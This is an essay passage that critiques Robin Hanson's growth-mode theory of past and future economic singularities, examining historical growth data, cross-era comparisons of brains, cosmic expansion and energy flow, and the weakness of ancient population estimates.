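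The choice of region also matters, and on a regional scale the Industrial Revolution looks like a late stage of a long change. In *The Industrial Revolution and the Great Divergence*, Broadberry (2020) finds that Britain and the Netherlands pulled ahead of the richest part of China from around 1700. In *Innovation and the Great Divergence*, Broadberry and Zhai (2025) treat north-west Europe's rise after 1700 as the continuation of a process that began in the 14th century, while income per person in the Yangzi Delta trended downward.

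A data series for the world economy can look smooth even if growth jumped suddenly in every country. Suppose ten equally large economies each switch suddenly from growing 0.1% a year to growing 2%, one at a time, 20 years apart. World growth rises to 0.3% when the first economy switches, 0.9% when the third does and 1.7% when the sixth does, and it reaches 2% only when the last one switches, 180 years after the first.

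A growth-rate discontinuity can also occur without any country's growth rate changing. If one tiny economy had always grown 2% a year while the rest of the world grew 0.1%, most of the rise in world growth would take place within about 230 years, once that economy became large enough to matter. That is a third of the world's old doubling time of nearly 700 years, so the rise would count as a discontinuity.

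### The long Malthusian era

The economic historian Gregory Clark draws the starkest contrast between the periods before and after industry. He argues in *A Farewell to Alms* (2006) that the average person in 1800 was no better off than the average person in 100,000 BCE. Technology improved at well under 0.1% a year, but population growth absorbed the gains. Since about 1820, incomes in the richest countries have risen to between 10 and 20 times the world average of 1800. A reviewer of the book in The New York Review of Books thought that nothing in human history had come closer to a Big Bang.

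If Clark is right, total output may have grown steadily in the farming era, as Hanson thinks, while living standards did not improve. The later rise in income per person also required birth rates to fall, so that gains from technology raised individual incomes instead of supporting a larger population.

Clark has described the timing of the break in different ways. In the 2006 draft of his book, he writes that English productivity growth had fluctuated irregularly since 1200, so that one could argue for a break in 1600, 1800 or 1860. He calls the classic Industrial Revolution of 1760–1860 a "blip" on a longer rise in knowledge. But in Clark (2014), *The Industrial Revolution*, productivity growth rises from close to zero to close to 1% a year, apparently within 50 years of 1800.

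Clark's own productivity series is open to serious objections. It implies that England was no more productive in the mid-19th century than in the 15th. Broadberry argues that Clark's related income estimates are unreliable because they are based on a constant number of working days per year, when the working year became much longer after the Black Death. Bouscasse and colleagues also found an error in the 2010 version of the productivity series that produced a false drop of about 22% between 1540 and 1550. Clark later corrected the error, but his series still differs substantially from theirs.

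### Earlier growth that faded

The period before 1800 included growth as well as stagnation. In *Efflorescences and economic growth in world history* (2002), the sociologist Jack Goldstone uses the word "efflorescence" for a long spell in which population, living standards, cities and technology all advance together. He finds such spells in medieval Europe, Golden Age Holland and Qing China, among other places, but none of these spells led to an industrial society.

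These golden ages can fit the Malthusian account, in which population growth wipes out gains in income, if population responds slowly enough. In the model of Bouscasse and colleagues, doubling people's income raises population growth by only 3 to 6 percentage points per decade, and the population takes more than a century to recover half of its losses after a plague. Productivity growth of 3% per decade could therefore double real wages in the long run, even in a pre-industrial economy. If that growth stopped, wages would drift back down over several centuries.

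This makes a lasting break hard to recognise early. In 1700, England's growth would have looked much like another golden age. According to the model, its prospects changed because land became less important. Productivity growth of 6% per decade would eventually raise wages fourfold if land were as important as it was before industrialisation, but 19-fold if it were only as important as it was in 1860.

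Goldstone and Broadberry disagree about how unusual north-west Europe was before 1800. Goldstone long argued that the major economies of Europe and Asia were similar until the early 19th century. Broadberry (2021), in *Historical national accounting and dating the Great Divergence*, objects that Goldstone fails to separate two very different patterns of pre-industrial growth. Broadberry's 2020 survey contrasts Britain and the Netherlands, where spells of growth ended in plateaus and the next spell therefore started from a higher level, with the rest of Europe and Asia, where long periods of shrinking followed growth. If this is correct, Britain was already unusual centuries before steam power.

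### Explanations for the break

Goldstone thinks that modern growth required fossil-fuel engines, the use of empirical science to solve practical problems, and craftsmen and entrepreneurs who understood basic mechanics. In his view, these came together only in Britain and were unlikely to have done so elsewhere. *The Divergence of Cultures* (Goldstone 2010) partly revises his earlier position by tracing the cause back to about 1500, when a small number of Europeans began to reject the authority of classical and religious texts about nature. He still thinks that European and Asian economies remained similar for most of the time since then.

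In *The Past and the Future of Innovation* (2017), Joel Mokyr, an economic historian at Northwestern University, discusses three brakes on earlier growth, including population growth and plunder by rulers and foreign armies. Prosperity tended to attract plunder. For example, the southern Netherlands became rich in the early 16th century, but Spanish soldiers and heavy taxes then ruined it. Growth from trade and better markets was especially vulnerable to such losses, and would have run into diminishing returns even in peacetime.

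The third brake was ignorance. People knew how to make iron or brew dyes, but not why their methods worked, so they improved them mostly by luck and small adjustments. Water power, which had existed in the West since the first century BCE, improved slowly until the 18th century, when engineers began to use systematic experiments and mathematics and progress suddenly accelerated. Mokyr accepts that science mattered much less in some industries, such as textiles, where the inventors of the early machines needed little of it.

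The date of 1600 helps test such explanations. In the simple model of Bouscasse and colleagues, productivity rose by 34% between 1600 and 1680, and its growth rate hardly changed afterwards. Growth therefore probably did not start with the Glorious Revolution of 1688, as one prominent theory claims, although the revolution may have helped it continue by limiting the power of the English Crown and making property more secure. Printing, literacy and overseas trade fit the timing better, as does Mokyr's emphasis on knowledge. But many things changed in England around 1600, so the date alone cannot identify the cause.

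### Why causes matter for a forecast

Clark sorts theories of the Industrial Revolution into three kinds. In the first, something outside the economy, such as a change in political institutions, set it off. In the second, the economy was stuck in a stable, stagnant state until a shock moved it to a different one. In the third, growth emerged gradually from changes that were already under way. He points out that only the third kind makes the Industrial Revolution in any way inevitable. Under the other two, it might have come thousands of years later, or never.

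This is a problem for Hanson's forecasts of timing, which assume that the economy grows by a similar amount before each transition. If industry began because of an accident in one country, we can infer little about how long the industrial economy will last from the number of times the farming economy had doubled by that point.

His forecasts of speed face a different problem. If the Industrial Revolution was fast because coal replaced firewood and science replaced trial and error, its speed depended on how quickly people could dig mines, build engines and spread knowledge. Those rates do not determine how quickly a later technology could reproduce itself. An economy that no longer depends much on land also cannot get the same boost a second time.

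Hanson can answer that similar patterns may have different causes. His own theory already links farming to the spread of seeds and industry to networks of specialists. He does need the sizes of the jumps to come from the same distribution, which is possible even if their causes differ. An insurer can predict how many houses will burn down next year without knowing what will start each fire. But the insurer has records of thousands of fires, while Hanson has two jumps in human history. With so few cases, a shared mechanism would be one of the main reasons to expect the next jump to resemble the last, and historians' explanations give little sign of one.

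Even if the Industrial Revolution had its own causes, it can still be compared loosely with other jumps in growth. Land was once the main input that people could not increase, and growth became much faster when land mattered less. Hanson expects something similar if machines can replace human labour. The speed of growth would then depend on how fast people, or machines, could build more machines.

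### Whether the singularity has already happened

A few writers go further and argue that the Industrial Revolution was itself the singularity. In *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone*, a short blog post he calls a "semi-crank pet notion", the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2010) writes that the singularity had ended by the close of 1918. He finds everything people expect from a future singularity in the long 19th century. Technology grew exponentially and unpredictably, railways and telegraphs overcame distance, and people became dependent on machines. He suggests markets and bureaucracies as the vast inhuman systems that process information.

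Brad DeLong, who built most of the output series that Hanson used, agrees. DeLong (2013), in *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"*, argues that before 1800, an economy looked much the same at the end of a century as at the beginning. Most people in the richest places no longer farm, weave or dig, and those who do mainly control machines. He also thinks the change is unfinished, since in 2013 at least a quarter of the world's people still lived much like their pre-industrial ancestors.

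Shalizi's list is about how deeply life changed. Judged by growth rates, 1918 is too early an end date, because the shortest doubling of world output on Christiano's list, about 15 years, ended around 1975. De Long's version fits the figures better because he divides the transformation into two stages, 1750–1870 and 1870–2010. Hanson's four-term sum similarly splits the Industrial Revolution into two smaller speed-ups.

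*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) uses a stricter definition, under which no past transition was a singularity because new norms and institutions eventually brought each disruption under control. Makrehchi and Shalizi disagree mostly about what "singularity" means. Neither definition rules out a second break, and a singularity in the 19th century would be what Hanson's theory predicts.

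## Whether one quantity can be followed from the cosmos to the economy

Economic historians measure the break around the Industrial Revolution by comparing output with output, or wages with wages, but Hanson's longest list of eras compares different kinds of things. In his IEEE Spectrum article, he suggests that two eras may have come before foraging, one in which the universe grew and one in which animal brains did. He calls these early eras very speculative, but says that the universe, brains and the three human economies each "doubled in size at fixed intervals" until something much faster took over. If the two early eras belong on the list, the number of past speed-ups rises from two to four, and the pattern is harder to dismiss as a coincidence.

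A growth rate stays the same if we switch from grams to tonnes, but not if we switch to a different property of the same object. If a cube's edge doubles every 30 years, its volume doubles every 10. There is nothing about the cube from which we could work out which of the two rates to compare with the growth of an economy.

### How Hanson measures brain growth

Hanson estimates that maximum brain size has doubled every 34 million years since the Cambrian explosion, about 550 million years ago, when animals first became common in the fossil record. He did not get this from a series of ever larger brains. He combined two other trends from a 1983 paper by the palaeontologist Dale Russell. In one, the mass of the largest animal doubled every 70 million years. In the other, relative brain size doubled every 50 million years. Relative brain size is brain volume divided by body volume to the power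 2/3, which allows for the fact that bigger animals have bigger brains. Brain size is therefore

brain size = relative brain size × (body size)^(2/3)

and the number of doublings per million years is

(2/3)/70 + 1/50 = 0.0095 + 0.0200 = 0.0295

This gives one doubling every 34 million years, or about 16 doublings since the Cambrian.

The calculation describes a real brain only if one animal holds the records for both body size and relative brain size, and no animal today does. A person weighing 65 kg has a brain of about 1.35 kg. A 100-tonne blue whale with the same relative brain size would need a brain of about 180 kg, but the heaviest known brain, the sperm whale's, weighs about 8 kg. The calculated maximum is therefore more than 20 times too large.

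If the gap had always been this wide, it wouldn't affect the doubling time, but the first animals were much more alike, and one species may well have held both records. In that case the size of the largest real brain has doubled about 12 times instead of 16, or once every 47 million years. The difference matters for Hanson's forecasts. In his 2008 article, he says that the industrial economy had doubled 10 times and would match the 16 doublings of the brain era by about 2075. At that rate of 11 years per doubling, it would match 12 doublings by about 2030.

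The sperm whale also shows that having the largest brain does not lead to an economy. Hanson accepts that maximum brain size "does not translate very directly into world product". He says economic growth could not begin until a land animal had both hands and a human-sized brain. He includes the brain era because brain growth seems to him the relevant kind of growth before humans spread. Brain size is also not a direct measure of intelligence. In *New report*, a post about his work on the intelligence explosion, Yudkowsky argues that the growth of our ancestors' brains is evidence that extra brain tissue was becoming more useful to them, presumably because its wiring had improved. He does not think it shows how much intelligence a larger brain adds.

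### Changing the quantity between eras

In *The Singularity and economic history* (2011), the blogger Steve Hsu quotes a paper in which Hanson says that the foraging population grew about 150 times faster than animal brains. That ratio compares the doubling time of a maximum, the size of the largest brain, with the doubling time of a total, the number of people alive. Two different quantities can grow at different rates without either speeding up, so the ratio cannot show that growth accelerated.

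We get a different answer if we follow brain size across the boundary. The passage Hsu quotes also says that our ancestors' brains tripled. If this took two million years, they doubled about every 1.3 million years, 27 times as fast as the long-run trend rather than 150 times. Following population back into the brain era is no easier, because nobody has a reason to think that the number of our animal ancestors grew steadily for 550 million years.

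The later transitions do not have this problem. Farmers and foragers both belong to the human population, so the faster-growing farmers could overtake the foragers, as in Hanson's model of a fast sector inside a slow economy. The human population did not begin as a small part of maximum brain size, nor brain size as a small part of the universe's volume, so neither could overtake the older quantity this way. Hanson's fitted curves therefore begin with foraging, two million years ago. His tables also list the brain era, but the fit does not include it.

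### The universe did not double at fixed intervals

Distances between far-apart galaxies currently grow by about 7% per billion years. The volume of a large region of space grows three times as fast, or about 21%, so its doubling time is

0.693 / 0.215 = 3.2 billion years

If we measure the universe by volume, its doubling time is about 95 times as long as the 34 million years for brains, which is within the range of 60 to 250 that Hanson gives for past speed-ups. If we use distance instead, the doubling time is 9.7 billion years and the speed-up is about 285, which is outside the range. Whether the universe fits the pattern therefore depends on an arbitrary choice between volume and distance.

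More seriously, the present expansion rate is a poor guide to the past. Korotayev (2024), in *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History*, dates the period in which matter dominated the expansion from about 47,000 years to about 9.8 billion years after the big bang. During that time, the temperature of the radiation filling space fell in proportion to time to the power −2/3. Expansion cools radiation by stretching its waves, so when distances double, the temperature halves. Distances must therefore have grown as time to the power 2/3, and volume as the cube of that:

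volume = constant × (t^(2/3))³ = constant × t²

The growth rate of t² is 2/t, so it keeps falling as the universe ages. The volume doubles each time the age increases by 41%. When the universe was 100 million years old, the next doubling took 41 million years. At one billion years old it took 410 million, and at five billion it took about 2.1 billion. The volume doubled about 35 times during the whole period, but only twice in the second half. Until the universe was about 80 million years old, its volume was doubling faster than animal brains, for which Hanson gives an average doubling time of 34 million years.

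Growth was also slowing in the earlier period, when radiation dominated and volume rose as t^1.5. Since then, the dark energy that now drives the expansion has been pushing it towards exponential growth, with a doubling time of nearly four billion years. A fixed doubling time therefore describes the distant future of the universe better than its past. On semi-log axes, the cosmic era before the first animals is a curve that keeps flattening rather than the first straight segment in a series.

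### Energy flow as a common measure

Chaisson calculates the same quantity for every kind of system. This quantity, energy rate density, is the energy that flows through a system per unit of time, divided by the system's mass. The Sun's output is enormous, but its mass is so large that it releases only about 0.0002 watts per kilogram. A 70 kg person who eats 2,700 kilocalories a day uses about 130 watts, or nearly 2 watts per kilogram.

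| System | Watts per kilogram |
|---|---|
| Milky Way | 0.00001 |
| Sun | 0.0002 |
| Plants | about 0.1 to 1 |
| Animal bodies | 0.3 to 10 |
| Human brain | 15 |
| Foraging society, 300,000 years ago | 3 |
| Farming society, 10,000 years ago | 10 |
| Industrial society, 200 years ago | 50 |
| Richest societies today | 200 |
| Laptop | 28 |
| Car | 100 |
| Boeing 747 | 2,700 |

Chaisson prefers energy to information because he finds information hard to define and harder to measure. He treats energy rate density as a measure of complexity, and argues that it has risen faster during biological evolution than during physical evolution, and faster still during cultural evolution. Some machines already have a higher energy rate density than the people who built them, and the figure is rising faster for machines as a group than for societies.

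He bases on these figures his view that the technological singularity, which he thinks is near, is no more fundamental than the origin of stars, life, many-celled organisms or language. New kinds of system have often coexisted with older ones, as animals did with plants, and he thinks people and machines may do the same. He says his data are not accurate enough to show whether machines will supplant us. The data also cannot show how fundamental the singularity is compared with earlier changes. Ranking it against the origin of language, for example, would require knowing how much each raises the measure, and he gives no figure for language.

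Anyone with a wattmeter and a scale can check much of this measure, and it doesn't depend on a list of major events. It is less clear that it tracks complexity. In a reply to Chaisson, Modis calls it the best attempt to quantify complexity he has seen, but objects that nobody will accept that cycling is ten times as complex as playing the violin, or that a jet engine is a thousand times as complex as a mammal. The first figure should be four, since Chaisson gives 5 watts per kilogram for the violinist and 20 for the cyclist, but the objection still holds. A 60-watt incandescent bulb weighs about 30 grams, so it uses about 2,000 watts per kilogram, which is more than 100 times the value for a human brain and close to that of the airliner.

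Energy rate density also fails to measure improvements in efficiency. Among the computers on Chaisson's list, it rises from 6.4 watts per kilogram for ENIAC in the 1940s to 32 for the Cray-1 supercomputer of the 1970s, then falls to 28 for a laptop. Chaisson writes that this growth parallels Moore's law and may be the underlying reason for it, but the increase is about two doublings in half a century. A quantity that doubles every 18 months would double 33 times in that period.

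The choice of mass matters even more. For society, Chaisson divides all the energy people use, about 18 trillion watts, by the mass of their bodies alone. He leaves out buildings, roads and machines because he wants to measure the flow through the human network. His calculation therefore counts the petrol a car burns but not the mass of the car. If each person's share of buildings, roads and vehicles weighs 50 tonnes, including that mass would cut the world average from about 50 watts per kilogram to 0.05, which is less than a plant's. A car's own score depends on whether idle time is counted. Chaisson averages its daily fuel use over six hours of driving, and averaging it over the full day would cut the score to about a quarter.

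Even if we accept the figures, they do not show steady exponential growth within each era. Chaisson plots societies and machines on log-log axes and interprets the straight lines as exponential growth, but because time is counted back from the present, they indicate hyperbolic growth. He also notes that the values for individual types of system often rise quickly and then level off, so his overall curve joins many S-curves. It moves from galaxies to stars to plants because each new kind of system has a higher value than the last, and no single system grows over the whole curve.

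### Cosmic development slowed before life sped up

Korotayev's 2024 paper supports the conclusion that the early universe does not belong in a series of accelerations. He lists the phases of cosmic history from the first instant to about nine billion years after the big bang, and treats the start of each as a step up in complexity. These steps came further and further apart. Matter had passed through several phases within the first second, but atoms formed only after hundreds of thousands of years, and the first stars after about 150 million. He fits the equation

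rate = 0.549 / (years since the big bang)

with an R-squared of 0.999996. The curve is almost the mirror image of the one he fitted to milestones on Earth, which rises as the years left before 2027 or 2029 run out.

The fit is too good to be informative, as Korotayev concedes in his paper. For a phase that begins when the universe has age t₁ and ends at age t₂, he calculates the rate as 1/(t₂ − t₁) and assigns it to the midpoint, (t₁ + t₂)/2. Most phases end when the universe is many times as old as it was when they began, so the length is close to t₂ and the midpoint is close to half of t₂. The rate multiplied by the age is then close to 0.5, whatever the events were. For a phase that ends at ten times its starting age, the product is 0.61. A fitted constant of 0.549 therefore shows little more than that the phases differ greatly in length.

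Physics provides better evidence for the slowdown. Early in cosmic history, the temperature was proportional to one over the square root of time, so it fell extremely fast at first and then more slowly. Quarks, nuclei and atoms could combine into larger structures only once the universe was cool enough for each. Korotayev argues that his curve reflects this cooling and is not just numerology. He is right that the cooling would space such events further and further apart, but we already know this from cosmology, and the fitted curve adds nothing to it.

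He also finds a symmetry in the role of energy. The cosmic rate of change is proportional to the square of radiation energy, and the recent rate on Earth is proportional to the square root of world energy production. However, radiation energy here is a temperature, the typical energy of a single particle of radiation, while world energy production is the total amount people produce in a year. Calling both quantities "energy" does not show that one process connects them.

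Korotayev ends by asking why two such different mechanisms produce such similar curves. The most likely explanation is that dates spread over a log scale give a hyperbola, as they do in his curve for events on Earth. Counting time forwards from the big bang makes the curve fall, and counting back from a date near the present makes it rise.

### Rates look faster over shorter intervals

Even when the quantity stays the same, comparing eras of very different lengths can create a false acceleration. Philip Gingerich (1983), in *Rates of Evolution*, compared 521 measured rates of change in animals' bodies. In breeding experiments, which typically lasted about four years, the average rate was about 58,700 darwins, a unit of proportional change per million years. Among fossils separated by about four million years, it was 0.08 darwins. But the total change was similar, at roughly 24% in the experiments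 and 36% in the fossils. The fossil rates were much lower mainly because Gingerich divided a similar amount of change by a million times as many years.

Measured rates of change tend to be lower over longer intervals, partly because change often reverses. A species may grow larger for a thousand years and smaller for the next thousand, so a measurement over the whole period misses most of the change. If a trait drifts at random, its typical net change grows only with the square root of time, so an interval 100 times as long gives a rate only a tenth as high, although the process is the same.

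Measurement error can produce an even steeper pattern. A 5% error in the size of a bone is just as likely whether two specimens are ten years apart or ten million, but divided by ten years it looks like extremely fast evolution. In *Noise Leads to the Perceived Increase in Evolutionary Rates over Short Time Scales* (2024), O'Meara and Beaulieu show that such errors produce a hyperbola when rates are plotted against time. They got almost the same pattern when they randomly shuffled the amounts of change among the intervals. In *Causes and Consequences of Apparent Timescaling Across All Estimated Evolutionary Rates* (2021), Harmon and colleagues find the same tendency in genetic change and in the formation of new species. They discuss both statistical errors and real biological causes, so not every biologist treats the whole pattern as an artefact.

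Chaisson's figures for human societies, all in a single unit, can easily look like confirmation of Hanson's series of growth modes. Energy rate density rose 3.3-fold between his foragers and his farmers, 5-fold between the farmers and early industrial society, and 4-fold since then. These increases took 290,000, 9,800 and 200 years, which gives doubling times of about 167,000, 4,200 and 100 years, so growth seems to have sped up about 40-fold twice. Almost all of this apparent speed-up comes from dividing similar increases by ever shorter intervals, and figures for four dates cannot show whether growth within any interval was steady.

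The evidence from our ancestors' brains has the same weakness. Their brains grew 27 times as fast as the trend since the Cambrian, but over an interval only 1/275 as long. Random drift alone would make rates over such a short interval look about 17 times as high. We also chose this lineage because its brains had grown, whereas a random sample of animals would include many whose brains hardly changed.

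Hanson's human eras are less vulnerable, though to different degrees. A fair test compares intervals of the same length. World output grew 37-fold in the 20th century, but at the farming era's average rate it would have grown about 8% in a century. On Christiano's list of doublings since the year 0, every doubling that ended by 1765 took at least 200 years. No error or brief boom in the farming era could raise its growth to 37-fold in a century, so the industrial speed-up is real even if its exact size is uncertain.

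The 250-fold speed-up at the start of farming is harder to interpret because it compares average growth over two million years of foraging with average growth over several thousand years of farming. Many booms and crashes could have cancelled out in Hanson's average for foragers, a doubling time of about 224,000 years. The first people to spread through the Americas were foragers, but they must have multiplied far faster than that. Farming may still have caused a great and lasting acceleration.

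### Which events belong together

In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about whether one could infer anything about AI from such a list. Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Weak Inside View*, objected to extending a trend past a change in whatever had been causing it. For example, Moore's law depends partly on how fast human engineers think, so he saw no reason to expect it to hold unchanged once much faster minds did the engineering. He asked how surprised Hanson would be if the sequence of exponentials stopped. Hanson gave a chance of between a quarter and a half that it would not continue roughly as before.

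Yudkowsky preferred to follow what he called optimization, the power to find rare, useful designs among a vast number of useless ones. On this view, the amount of living matter is a poor guide to progress. He imagined replacing several tons of the earliest self-copying molecules with a few dozen modern cells. The mass of life would shrink, but evolution would advance by billions of years. Population can also mislead. If a new kind of wolf hunts 20% better but needs 10% more energy, it may replace the old kind while the number of wolves falls.

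Farming did not stand out when judged by optimization. When Hanson tested the theory against the major transitions, Yudkowsky replied that farming "didn't cross my mind" when he thought of major innovations. He later called it important, mainly because it supported about a hundred times as many brains and allowed some people to specialise. But the only past event he would compare in size with self-improving AI was the origin of life. He also objected to Hanson's use of "singularity" for brains, farming, industry and AI, because grouping them under one name came close to assuming the conclusion.

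Hanson, in *Abstraction, Not Analogy*, replied that any comparison must ignore some details, and that its purpose determines which ones. A hammer and a mask may be alike as wall decorations but quite different as things to carry in a toolbox. For the arrival of machine minds, he thought the useful concepts came from research on innovation and economic growth, which thousands of researchers had tested over decades. Yudkowsky had developed his own concepts, which few others had adopted. In a comment on *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes*, Hanson complained that he had tried to explain the pattern through deeper causes, while Yudkowsky kept calling it surface similarity.

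Hanson reasonably tried to test Yudkowsky's theory against history. He took it to predict that the greatest speed-ups would come from changes in the process that produces new designs, such as the arrival of human culture, with smaller ones from writing and science. He objected that writing did little to help farming, and that of five dramatic events in the early fossil record, at most two fitted the theory. Yudkowsky answered that he had never meant the theory to predict growth rates, and that an ordinary innovation could have a huge effect if it opened the way to many others. This answer makes his view more plausible but much harder to check, and he offered no way to measure optimization over history.

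But Hanson cited decades of testing of ideas about economies. Those ideas support putting farming and industry on the same list, since both changed how fast people could expand production, but they don't support adding the largest animal brain or the volume of space. This weakens one of his arguments against Yudkowsky, that the arrival of humans, farming and industry had raised growth rates by similar amounts. He could compare populations and output before and after the changes to farming and industry, but for the arrival of humans, the similarity depends on dividing the doubling time of a composite brain by that of a human population.

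## Whether figures for the distant past can bear the comparison

Population and output can at least be followed from foraging to industry, but nobody measured either for most of that time. No country held a modern census until the late 18th century, and most had none until the 19th or later. Figures for earlier dates are estimates, and the same few estimates appear in nearly every paper on long-run growth.

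### A few sources, copied many times

For dates before 10,000 BCE, Kremer used figures that the ecologist Edward Deevey published in 1960: 125,000 people in 1,000,000 BCE, one million in 300,000 BCE and 3.34 million in 25,000 BCE. Deevey calculated these by multiplying the area people inhabited by an assumed density. According to Roodman, Deevey used 85 million km² and 0.012 people per km² for 300,000 BCE.

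Hanson called Deevey's numbers "forty year old speculations" and replaced them with two newer estimates, but Roodman doubts that these are better. The first, about 10,000 people in 2,000,000 BCE, comes from genetic evidence. Genes can show roughly how many people left descendants who are alive today, which may be far fewer than the number alive at the time. Scientific American's *1 Million Years B.C.* reports another genetic estimate, a breeding population of 18,500 about a million years ago. That is about a seventh of Deevey's estimate of the total population at the same date, and both could be right.

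Hanson's other replacement is half a million people in 750,000 BCE, from a 1984 paper by Kenneth Weiss. Roodman found that Weiss's assumptions of 34.5 million km² of inhabited land and 0.28 people per km² give 9.7 million people instead. When Roodman wrote to him, Weiss readily assumed that the paper contained an error. A total of half a million would need a density of about 0.014 people per km², close to Deevey's, so the mistake may be in the density rather than the total.

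For population estimates from 10,000 BCE onwards, most authors rely on the *Atlas of World Population History* (1978) by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. McEvedy was a psychiatrist who wrote historical atlases for general readers. *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?* (Newberry, 2023) points out that McEvedy and Jones based their estimate for the period before 10,000 BCE partly on how densely gorillas live today.

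Kremer attributed the atlas's figures before 200 BCE to archaeological and anthropological evidence. Ben Garfinkel, in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity*, traced those from 10,000 to 400 BCE to a single speculative paragraph in a decades-old book. The numbers look like the product of a simple rule. In Kremer's table, world population roughly doubles every thousand years, from 7 million in 4000 BCE to 14 million in 3000, 27 million in 2000 and 50 million in 1000. Hanson's fitted doubling time for the farming era, 909 years, may therefore partly reflect one writer's rule of thumb.

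Newberry found that authors usually make small changes to earlier estimates, which were themselves revisions. Kremer took the atlas's figures, De Long took Kremer's, and Hanson took De Long's. The economic historian Angus Maddison, whose income estimates most of this research uses, also relied heavily on the atlas for population before 1500. World totals for the same date therefore rarely differ by more than about 30%, according to Roodman. De Long warned in *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.* (1998) that such agreement shows "just that they are the same", so it is weak evidence that the totals are accurate.

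### How the atlas fills its gaps

McEvedy and Jones were open about how little they knew, joking that "we haven't just pulled the figures out of the sky. Well, not often." The economic historian Timothy Guinnane quotes the joke at the start of *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* (2021), a detailed attack on economists who treat the atlas as data. He points out that McEvedy and Jones give population figures for Burma back to 400 BCE, but cite only a count of houses in 1783 and colonial censuses from 1871. For north-west Africa, they write that there is nothing on which to base a calculation before the 19th century, but they still give figures for earlier dates.

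Guinnane identifies several ways they filled such gaps. One was to work backwards from the first census. This can succeed where records of births and deaths survive, as they do in England from 1541, but few other places have them. Another was to copy growth rates from places that seemed similar. For example, they give Afghanistan half the population of Iran at every date before 1900, and they apply a single growth rate to about a third of all countries from the year 1 to 1000.

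McEvedy and Jones also estimated populations by judging how many people an economy could support. When economists use these estimates to measure economic growth, their reasoning is circular, because the estimates already depend on a judgment about the economy.

The atlas gives Portugal 900,000 people in 1400 and 1.25 million in 1500, an increase of 39%. Because of rounding alone, the increase could be anything from 19% to 58%.

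Guinnane mainly criticizes studies that compare countries, and some of these errors should partly cancel in a world total. If the atlas puts Burma too high and Portugal too low, the sum may still be about right. But errors that come from a shared assumption don't cancel, and the world total for the year 1 contains such an error. Guinnane quotes McEvedy and Jones defending their figure because it "fits better on the sort of exponentially rising curve" that they thought described human population growth. Later authors who used these figures to find the shape of the growth curve were therefore relying on data that partly assumed it.

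### One figure that decides the result

Kremer's table gives a world population of 4 million in 10,000 BCE, 170 million in the year 1 and 425 million in 1500. In the first 10,000 years, the population doubled 5.4 times, or once every 1,850 years. In the next 1,500 years, it doubled 1.3 times, or once every 1,130 years. The growth rate seems to have risen by about 60% within the farming era, as a theory of continuous acceleration predicts.

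Now suppose that the true population in the year 1 was 1.5 times as large, or 255 million. The first doubling time falls to 1,670 years and the second rises to 2,030, so the acceleration becomes a slowdown. An error of this size is realistic. The U.S. Census Bureau lists estimates for the year 1 that range from the atlas's 170 million to 400 million, and one of them, by the French demographer Jean-Noël Biraben, is exactly 255 million.

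| Population in the year 1 | Doubling time, 10,000 BCE to year 1 | Doubling time, year 1 to 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| 170 million (McEvedy and Jones) | 1,850 years | 1,130 years |
| 231 million (break-even) | 1,710 years | 1,710 years |
| 255 million (Biraben) | 1,670 years | 2,030 years |
| 300 million (United Nations, 1999) | 1,610 years | 2,980 years |

The table keeps Kremer's figures for the other two dates. Biraben's estimate for 1500 is slightly higher, at 460 million. Using it would shorten the later doubling time to about 1,760 years, but growth would still slow down.

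The population estimate for the year 1 matters so much because that year ends one period and begins the next. A higher estimate adds growth to the earlier period and removes it from the later one, which contains only 1.3 doublings. The estimate for 10,000 BCE matters less. It ranges from 1 million to 10 million, and growth accelerates from the first period to the second at either extreme. Changing this estimate alone would remove the acceleration only if it were below 400,000.

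The choice of starting date matters too. In Kremer's table the population rises only from 4 million to 5 million between 10,000 and 5000 BCE. If we start in 5000 BCE instead, the population doubles about every 980 years up to the year 1, compared with every 1,130 years in the period that follows. The apparent acceleration therefore depends on the very slow growth of the first five thousand years, for which the evidence is especially poor.

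Kremer anticipated some of these doubts. He argued that random errors would make his pattern harder to find. An estimate that is too low makes the growth after it look too fast, so small populations would seem to grow quickly. He also thought that if McEvedy and Jones had filled gaps by assuming exponential growth, this would favour the exponential theory over his own.

The first argument is correct for independent errors, but the second fails for the year 1. Biraben and the UN each give almost the same population for the years 1 and 1000, which implies little growth in between. McEvedy and Jones wanted a rising curve and chose a low figure for the year 1. This lowered estimated growth before that date and raised it afterwards, so an assumption of exponential growth helped produce the acceleration.

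### How population became output

Estimates of world output add another layer of assumption, because output is population multiplied by income per person and almost nobody recorded incomes. De Long inferred them from population growth. Between 1820 and the Second World War, world population grew faster when Maddison's estimate of average income was higher. Each extra percentage point of annual population growth went with about $1,165 more income per person, in 1990 prices. De Long assumed that the same relationship held in earlier times and ran it backwards. His results correspond roughly to

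income per person = $340 + $1,165 × population growth in % a year

so a population that grew 0.1% a year would have had an average income of about $460.

De Long's method extends a pattern from a period when incomes were escaping from subsistence to one when they mostly were not. Roodman compared its results with the figures that Maddison later published for earlier dates. In Maddison's figures, average income falls slightly between the years 1 and 1000, then rises by a quarter by 1500. De Long's method gives a large rise in the first period and a small one in the second.

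Maddison's early figures are not a reliable standard either. In *The Logic of the Malthusian*, a draft chapter, Gregory Clark describes Maddison's income estimates for the period before 1820 as "hazarded". Maddison estimates that income in western Europe more than doubled between the year 1 and 1820, whereas Clark argues that ordinary people in 1800 lived no better than their remote ancestors.

Roodman used Maddison's figures, with an assumed $400 a year for 10,000 BCE and earlier, and filled the gaps by letting income rise and fall with population. As he acknowledges, this method gets the Black Death wrong. His world average income falls from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400, although European survivors probably became richer.

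These choices make little difference to long-run growth before 1500. In De Long's preferred series, income per person stays between $89 and $143 until then, while population grows 3,400-fold. He also published a version in which income is constant until 1500, so output is population multiplied by $115. Testing a theory on output before 1500 is almost the same as testing it on population, so passing both tests is little more evidence for the theory than passing one.

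After 1800, the figures also depend on how new kinds of goods are valued. De Long thought that ordinary income figures miss the benefit of goods such as antibiotics and telephones. He estimated that about three-quarters of world spending went on things that did not exist in 1800, and "somewhat arbitrarily" added a further fourfold increase in output per person since then. Roodman rejects this adjustment because goods also became better and more varied between 800 and 1800, and De Long added nothing for those improvements.

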